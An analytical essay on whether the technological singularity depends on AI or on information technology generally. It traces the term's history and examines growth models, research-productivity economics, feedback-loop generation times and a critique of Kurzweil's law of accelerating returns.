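# Is the singularity specific to artificial intelligence, or a property of any information technology?

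## Two claims that share one name

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology advances so quickly that people can no longer follow or steer it. Most accounts attribute this speed to a feedback loop in which what a technology produces is used to improve that same technology. Some writers think the loop requires artificial intelligence (AI), machines that can do the thinking needed to design machines. Others think it has been running for decades, wherever engineers use computers to design faster computers.

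The name "singularity" covers two claims. The broad claim is that better information technology helps people make still better information technology, so progress accelerates. The narrow claim is that AI that can do the work of improving AI would drive rapidly accelerating progress, because human researchers would no longer limit it. Asking whether the singularity is specific to AI or a property of any information technology means asking which claim a believer in the singularity needs, and whether evidence for the broad claim, such as decades of ever cheaper computing, also supports the narrow one.

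### How the word changed hands

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. The recollection is only one sentence and contains no argument, but it concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

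Von Neumann's own writing points the same way. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* described an accelerating industrial revolution that had run up against a limit, which was geographic and political rather than technological. Industry had kept its dangers manageable by spreading over more territory and into larger political units, and the room for that was running out. According to the quotation site organism.earth, he also wrote that improvements in control "are really improvements in communicating information", and that the sum of progress there "is explosive". This comes close to the broad claim, though he does not say that the machines will design their successors.

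The statistician I. J. Good made that step in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965 by later writers). He opened by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he defined such a machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The early steps are hard to dispute if one accepts the definition, but an explosion need not follow, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount.

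In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a paper Good wrote in 1959. He also quotes Alan Turing's similar but earlier expectation, from 1951, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to this second line of thought. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence. Once such entities drove progress, it would go much faster and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge had read Ulam's sentence and judged that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the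 Singularity", and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He allowed that computer networks, human-computer interfaces or biology might produce the superhuman mind instead of AI.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the word's meaning back towards acceleration in general. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep impact, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to his "law of accelerating returns", under which technological evolution keeps speeding up, as biological evolution did before it.

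Yet Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the broad claim, relies on something very like the narrow one once human researchers become the bottleneck. He concedes that unenhanced humans will eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep up. To get past this limit, he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and working 1,000 times faster. He expects them first to develop technology that makes them even more intelligent. This is Good's loop with enhanced people in it as well as machines.

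### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized people who mixed all this into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the literature into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's school is Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones (with a constant doubling time), so forecasters can predict "with fair precision" when a technology such as AI will arrive.

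Yudkowsky placed Vinge in what he called the Event Horizon school. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the school's core claim is that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is "absolutely unpredictable". To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level, and by the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do.

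The Intelligence Explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stopped it. In later work, Yudkowsky called this process "cognitive reinvestment", by analogy with reinvesting profits.

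The three core claims are compatible and support each other. Faster technological change brings smarter-than-human minds nearer, and such minds would both make the future strange and use their intelligence to create still smarter minds. The strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. If the strong Event Horizon claim is true, nobody can make that prediction. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is true, the prediction underestimates the pace of change, because progress would speed up once fast artificial minds took over the research. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to work out the remaining conflict, between unpredictability and explosion. It looks milder, because one can expect a mind to become vastly powerful without knowing what it will do with the power.

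In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion match Yudkowsky's schools. The others are self-improving technology; the emergence of superintelligence; a phase transition to new forms of organisation; a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until there is a crisis; an inflexion point, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow; and infinite progress in a finite time.

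Two of the nine correspond to the two claims. The first is self-improving technology, which Sandberg defines as "Better technology allows faster development of new and better technology". This is the broad claim, but it covers all technology, not only information technology. He applies the label to an economic model in which human populations throughout history invent things by building on earlier inventions. The second is the intelligence explosion, where "smarter systems can improve themselves" in "a strong feedback loop". It matches the narrow claim imperfectly, because Sandberg writes of smarter systems, and the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, allows that people with computer-augmented or genetically altered brains might set off an explosion too. If they could, the narrow claim would be one instance of something wider than AI, though still much narrower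 than information technology.

### Four senses of the word

For judging whether AI is special, it is enough to keep four senses of "the singularity" apart.

One claim is that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. This is the mathematical meaning of "singularity", which Kurzweil illustrates with the function 1/x, whose value exceeds any limit as x shrinks towards zero. Hardly anyone believes that technology will do this. Sandberg regrets that the word has led people to assume the idea involves a literal infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical. He adds that a model containing an infinity can still describe growth well until shortly before that date, and that the infinity marks where the model stops applying, as infinities do in theories of gravity.

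Kurzweil holds a weaker idea, that change will become too fast for people to follow. He expects growth rates "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" but insists that they will remain finite. Whether change is too fast in this sense depends on the observer. He says the rupture will exist from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", so an enhanced mind might find the pace comfortable.

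The arrival of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considers the essence of the singularity, is an event that doesn't require acceleration. Sandberg gives a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, passes it, and stays ahead. The crossover could still feel like a sudden jump, because people notice differences in intelligence near their own level far more readily than differences among much duller systems.

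The last sense is a future that nobody can predict. Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to feel. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this sense with Vinge in an online discussion. Hal Finney began with an analogy he called attractive, in which posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects. If it holds, people cannot analyse posthumans, just as insects cannot understand human society. The analogy concerns a gap in ability, so it would hold just as well if the gap had opened slowly.

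In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and also described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. This is a claim about speed, and it could be true even if growth stays finite and superhuman intelligence has yet to arrive.

### What counts as information technology

In the strict sense, information technology is technology that stores, transmits or processes information, such as chips, disks, networks and software. AI is one kind of information technology, so the question is whether the singularity is specific to that kind or a property of every kind.

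Kurzweil uses the term much more widely. He counts human brain scanning among the exponentially improving information technologies, includes "the amount of human knowledge" among the things that grow, and expects "information-based technologies" to encompass all human proficiency within several decades. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes fitting his models to communication, genetic scanning, miniaturization and computers. One of his essays is titled "The new era of health + medicine as info-tech". The Alignment Forum follows his usage, illustrating the growth of information technology with gene sequencing and brain scanning alongside Moore's law. In this wide sense, an information technology is any technology whose progress has come to depend on information processing.

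The wide sense brings in more evidence, but it risks circular reasoning. If a field counts as an information technology once its progress becomes exponential, then the claim that information technologies progress exponentially is true by selection and predicts nothing. To avoid this, one has to classify a field by how people work in it, before looking at its progress curve.

### The narrow claim as a special case

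The narrow claim is a special case of the broad one, in which the technology is AI and its help grows until it does the whole job. The narrow claim therefore implies the broad one, but not the reverse. If AI that does AI research set off a runaway, at least one information technology would have sped up its own development, as the broad claim describes. But engineers could spend another fifty years using each generation of computers to speed up the design of the next, while some of the work still needed human judgment. The broad claim would then be true and the narrow claim false.

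Vinge imagined a darker version of such a world, in which machines never "wake up". Hardware performance would begin to level off early in the twenty-first century because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Some computers would be very powerful, but people would have no way to improve them further. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress". In his view, then, even ordinary improvement in computers eventually depends on machines taking over the thinking.

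The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Many writers have collected long historical series to show that change is accelerating. Sandberg points out that such series can support only the kind of singularity that grows out of a process already under way, and can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. A century of falling computing costs is therefore evidence for the broad claim but does not settle the narrow one. Likewise, a critic who shows that chips have stopped improving at the old rate has not shown that AI could never improve AI.

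Arguments for the singularity can also confuse two kinds of claim, one about when capable AI will arrive and the other about why progress would run away afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) separate them in their opening lines, where human-level AI "this century" is one possibility and an explosion shortly after it is another. Vinge makes both claims. He bases his date, between 2005 and 2030, largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he bases the runaway on what greater-than-human minds would do. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also addresses timing through hardware, comparing estimates of the brain's processing power with the time hardware will take to match it.

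Being right or wrong about when human-level AI will arrive settles little about whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and vice versa. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his timing but barely affects his argument about machines that design machines. Similarly, a forecaster could use the trend in chips to predict the right year for human-level AI and still be wrong to expect an explosion after it.

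Three questions help decide whether a technology is an example of the loop. The first is whether its output feeds its own improvement. A computer that lays out the circuits of the next computer meets this test. A product that sells well, and so attracts more money for research, has a weaker loop that runs through the market, and plenty of products have had that without anyone expecting a singularity from them. The second question is how much of the necessary work the technology does. If a tool does only a tenth of the work, people still do the rest at their own speed, however fast the tool becomes. The third is whether the pace of improvement rose as a result. Growth by the same percentage every year may reflect a loop, or only that more people and more money went into the work each year.

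## How strong a feedback loop must be

A technology can help improve itself and still progress more and more slowly. Suppose each version of a design program makes its own programmers somewhat more productive, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the productivity, each version takes longer to write than the one before. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how strongly the rate of improvement responds to the level already reached.

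### The growth exponent

The usual way to express this is a differential equation, an equation for a rate of change:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent r is the strength of the feedback. If r = 0, the speed never changes, so the technology contributes nothing to its own improvement. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

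Each time A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an increase but proceeds at 2^r times the speed, so it takes 2^(1-r) times as long. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before. With r = 1, all doublings take equally long, which is exponential growth. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

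| Exponent r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10,230 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | about 750 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | about 140 years |
| 1 | 1 | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | about 75 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | just under 20 years |

Every row except the top one describes a technology that builds on itself. With r = 0.5, A grows as the square of time, so the yearly gains keep getting bigger but the percentage growth rate falls. The broad claim is that progress in information technology accelerates. This requires an exponent above 0 if "accelerates" refers to absolute gains, and above 1 if it refers to percentage growth.

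When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026) calls this "singular growth" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The threshold makes little difference in the short run. If the first doubling takes ten years, the first three take 32 years at r = 0.9 and 28 years at r = 1.1. A reaches infinity only at r = 1.1, but with rough data the two cases would be hard to tell apart for decades.

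The exponent can also change when AI replaces human engineers. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that the growth rate of AI depends on the intelligence of its engineers. While people do the engineering, growth is exponential because human intelligence stays constant. Once AI matches the engineers and takes over, its own level A replaces that constant, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². Kendiukhov puts the human mind at 100 times the level of present AI and assumes that AI at first doubles every 18 months, the old doubling time of processor performance. With these values, AI matches the engineers in about ten years and reaches infinity about 2.2 years later.

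He offers these numbers only as an illustration, and the exponent of 2 rests on the generous assumption that improvements never get harder to find. A more robust result is that the later exponent cannot be inferred from past growth, because some value of k will fit the exponential trend so far whatever relation one assumes between an engineer's intelligence and the growth of AI.

### Human researchers and machine researchers

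The economist Charles Jones built the growing difficulty of research into his model. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to earlier theories in which a larger research effort should produce faster growth, because the records of industrialized countries did not show it. The central equation of his alternative is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work and poor coordination, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers achieve only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β (beta) accounts for fishing out, the tendency for good ideas to become scarcer as researchers find the easy ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A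 cuts the growth rate that the same team can achieve by 29 percent.

Suppose first that people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate n. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Percentage growth stays constant only when these two rates are equal, so technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β. If it starts out growing faster than that, A^β rises faster than L^λ and growth slows, and if it starts out slower, growth speeds up. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a research workforce that grows 4 percent a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.6 × 4 / 0.5 = 4.8 percent a year.

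The exponent on A in this example is only 0.5, so with a fixed team the percentage growth rate would fall toward zero. The rate holds steady at 4.8 percent because of hiring, which the growth curve alone does not show.

Now suppose the technology supplies the researchers. In the version that Ord takes from recent studies of AI, A is the efficiency of the AI software and C is the stock of computing hardware devoted to research. The number of AI researchers is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. Putting CA in place of L gives

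dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

If C stays fixed, this is the simple equation again, with r = 1+λ-β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but also makes the next percentage improvement 2^β times as hard. Growth runs away when λ exceeds β. (Michael Kremer's model of human population has a similar structure, with people as the researchers whose number rises with technology.)

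With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, human researchers produced steady growth of 4.8 percent a year. With machine researchers, the same values give an exponent of 1.1, so growth becomes infinite at a finite date. If β is 0.9 instead, human researchers would have produced growth of 2.7 percent a year. The exponent with machine researchers is then 0.7, and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

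Human-driven growth settles at λn/β, so dividing the technology's growth rate by n gives λ/β, and growth runs away if this ratio exceeds 1. A rough test, which doesn't require knowing λ or β separately, is therefore whether the technology grew faster than the workforce that produced it. In the example, the workforce grows at 4 percent, so a technology growing at 4.8 percent passes and one growing at 2.7 percent fails. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) takes λ as 1 and estimates β at about 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy and about 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip. The economy fails the test by a wide margin. Chips pass, but the test concerns what would happen if a technology supplied all its own researchers, which chips have not done. The values of λ and β for AI software are a separate empirical question.

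An exponent above 1 makes growth run away, but how soon it reaches infinity depends heavily on the size of the artificial workforce. If growth under machine researchers starts at 4.8 percent a year with r = 1.1, it reaches infinity in about 208 years. If the hardware can run ten times as many AI researchers as there were human ones, growth starts about four times as fast and reaches infinity in 52 years.

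Ord calls this more a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion, because A measures efficiency, so the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent if that were more effective. But the model doesn't cover the growth of intelligence itself, which was the subject of Good's argument.

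### When machines do only part of the research

The equation L = CA assumes that no step of the research needs a person. If a project takes 100 days and a tool can do 90 days' worth of the work, the other ten days remain however fast the tool gets, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. In general, if a tool speeds up a share s of the work without limit, the whole speeds up at most 1/(1-s) times, a result known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. The limit is 2 at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the limit by ten, as much as going from 0 to 90 percent does. A tool that does its 90 days' work ten times faster cuts the project to 19 days, which is already more than half the maximum speedup.

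A tenfold speed-up in research does not by itself change the exponent. If all research in the human-driven example with β = 0.5 suddenly becomes ten times as fast, growth jumps from 4.8 to 48 percent a year. But the easy improvements also run out ten times as fast, and growth drifts back down to 4.8 percent. Technology ends up 100 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about 96 years of ordinary progress. Economists call this a level effect. The temporary burst of growth might well look like a singularity to people living through it.

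Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same result in a more general form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat research as a large set of complementary tasks, meaning that a lot of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If machines take over some tasks and then no more, human labour on the remaining tasks soon limits the whole, and long-run growth returns to its old rate. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth is still exponential, but at a permanently higher rate because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

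The model of Aghion and colleagues produces a singularity only if machines can do every task and existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier in absolute terms. In the notation used above, the second condition is that β is below 1. This agrees with the condition that λ exceed β, because their model has no stepping on toes, so λ is 1.

The conclusion depends heavily on how well one task can stand in for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Aghion and colleagues assume a value below 1. At exactly 1, extra output from machines can partly make up for scarce human work, and a singularity becomes possible with only half of the tasks automated in both research and goods production. Above 1, researchers are no longer necessary, and piling up machines is enough for an explosion, with or without AI. They take this as one reason to prefer a value below 1, which is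 sensible because people have been piling up machines for two centuries without an explosion.

An AI that does every task may not be enough either. Fishing out would presumably affect an AI as it affects people. In Aghion and colleagues' comparison, a better fisherman does not put more fish in the pond. They allow that an AI might avoid another obstacle, the growing time human researchers must spend learning what is already known, if it could take in far more of that knowledge.

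Tasks that machines can do but that hardly improve are another obstacle. Computers became about 10^11 times as fast between 1943 and 2016, whereas power plants made modest gains and face a thermodynamic ceiling. If both are essential, power plants limit overall growth. Aghion and colleagues write that growth depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economic growth did not accelerate while computing did. A feedback loop could therefore run away within one technology while changing the rest of the economy much less.

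The size of this slowdown in practice is disputed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to US data going back to 1950. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last of the tasks that hold everything else back. The draft is preliminary, and its record of which tasks were automated and when comes from queries to ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

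*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than the economists are willing to imagine. They disagree about how soon s will get close to 1, which can't be determined from the algebra.

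### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything faster than exponential growth ends in infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The logarithm rises without limit, so the percentage growth rate does too, and A eventually overtakes every exponential, which is what "super-exponential" means. But the logarithm rises too slowly for A ever to become infinite. A squares at equal intervals, for instance from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This is double exponential growth. Aghion and colleagues likewise distinguish explosions in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite from those in which output becomes infinite on a particular date.

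Under a rule dA/dt = f(A), growth is singular if A reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is the sum of the times taken by each small step upward, and a step at height A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). The sum is finite when f(A) is A^2, or even A^1.001, but infinite when f(A) is A log A, so a small difference in the strength of the feedback can decide whether growth is singular.

The logarithmic rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form. Ord concedes that the rule would fail if ideas became even a little harder to find or researchers duplicated even a little of each other's work. He says the case would be little more than an interesting footnote if time did not also enter in another way.

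### Why the length of the loop matters

In a differential equation, every improvement, however small, contributes immediately to the next one. Real loops have a delay, because someone has to train the new AI model or make the new chip before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

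If the generation time never changes, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of loops fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, let r = 2 and k = 1, and start at A = 1. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one year. If each loop takes a year, A is only 2 by then, and it grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four years. This growth is double exponential, but A stays finite.

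Growth is singular only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox. Loops lasting a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, meet it because they add up to one year. Ray Solomonoff's early model of chips designed by AI has loops that shrink this way. Loops lasting one year, then a half, a third and a quarter, and so on, do not meet it, because their sum grows without limit. This difference is decisive mathematically but matters less in practice, since even the slower schedule would complete about 270 million loops in twenty years.

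How much each loop achieves matters surprisingly little, as long as the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, each loop multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth loop takes 1/n of a year, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth loop adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, and A goes to infinity in finite time. Doubling times can't be used in place of generation times here, because they can fall towards zero when each loop achieves more and more, even if the loops stay just as long.

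Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software wrapped around it. But that software is a tiny part of what makes an AI system good, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if nothing else improved. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably before they reach a minimum.

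If each loop improves A by the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first, A grows exponentially at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling, completing an S-shaped curve.

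The ceiling could be the limit of what any intelligence can do, or a much earlier limit set by the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or a shortage of data to learn from. Whether the ceiling or the floor on generation times limits growth first depends on the numbers. In the example with r = 1.1 and a starting growth rate of 4.8 percent, the first doubling takes 14 years, and 38 doublings pass before one takes only a year. By then A would be about 270 billion times its starting level. A loop that weak would probably hit a ceiling long before the floor on generation times mattered.

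Fast growth can still be dangerous without being super-exponential. If each loop took a month and doubled A, growth would be only exponential, but A would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord gives a milder example, in which AI speeds up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers that come with it.

### What an infinite value means

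Whether growth looks exponential can depend on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds. Ord sees no general agreement on which kind of scale is the natural one for AI. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, however, because if one goes to infinity on some date, so does the other.

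Some changes of measure can create a singularity. Suppose engineers rate an AI system by how many tasks it completes, on average, before it fails. The figure is about 100 at 99 percent reliability, about 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent. Nothing extraordinary has happened to the system at that point, and a graph of its reliability would just reach 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from how people measure a thing rather than from the thing itself.

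He thinks a popular measure of AI progress has the same weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons". An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI fails half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. And because the measure is of task length, a rise in it would not by itself shorten the loop from one AI model to the next.

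As Sandberg argued, a model can be useful without its infinity being literal. Take the case of r = 2 with a first doubling of ten years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, are complete about a week before the twenty years are up, and everything from there to infinity belongs to that last week. A critic who calls the last week impossible is right and has said nothing about the thousandfold increase. (The floor on generation times is a better objection, because by the sixth doubling the model already requires A to double in under four months.)

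Sandberg describes an economics paper that accepted only equations under which knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. Among power laws, only r = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both conditions. The conditions come from requiring the equation to hold for all time, past and future, which Sandberg considers unwarranted for such an abstract model.

To recognise a singular process before it reaches the singularity, Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that rises above its exponential trend. Such growth would be a warning, but not necessarily of a singularity. Ord points out that if a measure of AI capability grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, it would be growing as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential but finite at every date, though many readers of the economic models would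 take it for an approach to infinity. Whether a process is singular depends on the whole course of the curve, and stronger growth later can make up for a stretch of weak growth. An exponent measured over a few years is some evidence about what comes next, but it cannot confirm a singularity or rule one out.

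## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is the best-known and most sweeping form of the broad claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented it as a property of any evolutionary process, biological or technological.

### How one stage leads to the next

The law starts from positive feedback, in which the methods produced at one stage help create the next. DNA gave life a way to record its designs, and later evolution built on those records. Engineers use computer-aided design tools to produce better computers. Kurzweil concludes that progress speeds up exponentially and that its "returns", by which he means speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, also grow exponentially.

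As computing becomes cheaper, people also spend more on improving it. Kurzweil argues that this spending produces a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises.

The last step deals with the limits of each paradigm, Kurzweil's term for a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. A paradigm follows an S-curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank during the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which already had a market in portable radios, then replaced them. Overall growth is therefore a cascade of S-curves, as one paradigm replaces another.

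Strictly, the broad claim is only about feedback through better tools. Feedback through money is weaker, and any successful product has it. Neither kind guarantees that a new paradigm will be ready when the old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil infers from history that one will be.

Kurzweil also claims that paradigm shifts come twice as fast every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, whereas the twentieth brought only about 25 (in 2004 he said 20). A steady doubling every decade would give about 14,800 years for the twenty-first century and 14 for the twentieth, and he adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating. Nobody has defined a year of progress precisely enough for a second person to count it. Computing power per dollar is a better test because other people can measure it.

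### The 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The chart has a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth would be a straight line, but his points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and the trend began before they existed.

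Kurzweil's 49 famous machines could have been picked to fit his law, but *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar result with six series that record the best storage, bandwidth and computing speed achieved at each date. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The paper rejected constant exponential growth in all six and found that their doubling times had shortened. Kurzweil was right that information technology had accelerated over the long run.

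It is much less clear whether computing followed Kurzweil's double exponential. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. All the curves were close together over the historical data but diverged widely beyond it. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored better than the infinite curve in five of six data series, and the infinite curve scored better than the double exponential in four, but the margins were too small to be conclusive. Joined exponentials would mean that the growth rate of computing rose once and then stayed constant. The economist William Nordhaus had interpreted his own data that way, with the break around the Second World War.

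### The equations and their solutions

Kurzweil gave the law a mathematical form in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He writes V for computing power per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, so W grows exponentially, as W = W0e^(c1c2t). In the notation used earlier, the growth exponent r is 1.

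Kurzweil assumes this exponent and does not derive it. He calls the assumption conservative because innovations often multiply each other's effects. He does not account for the opposite tendency, fishing out, which would push the exponent below 1.

Since his data show the growth rate rising, he adds the resources N that society spends on computation and lets them grow exponentially:

N = c3e^(c4t)

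dW/dt = c2NV

The solution is W = W0 exp((c1c2c3/c4)e^(c4t)), which is double exponential growth. (W0 is a constant of integration, not the starting value of W.) All the extra acceleration comes from N. If N stayed constant, growth would again be only exponential, however much computers helped to design computers.

The 2001 essay contains an incorrect version of the same derivation. Its final formula, Ca(Cb^(Cct))^(Cdt), has two exponents whose product is proportional to t². This growth is faster than exponential but slower than double exponential, because the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially.

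Kurzweil then fits a curve to his machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

log10 S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The doubling time on this curve falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

The fitted curve is hard to reconcile with the explanation. For the model to produce it, c4 must be about 0.012, so spending on computation must have grown by only 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2 percent growth, it would have been roughly $280 billion in 1900, far too much for an industry that then consisted of mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far faster, so extra money bought much less than a proportional increase in progress. If spending had grown by 10 percent a year, doubling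 it would have sped up progress by only about 9 percent. Duplicated effort and fishing out, the two effects that slow progress in Jones's model of research, could both produce such a result.

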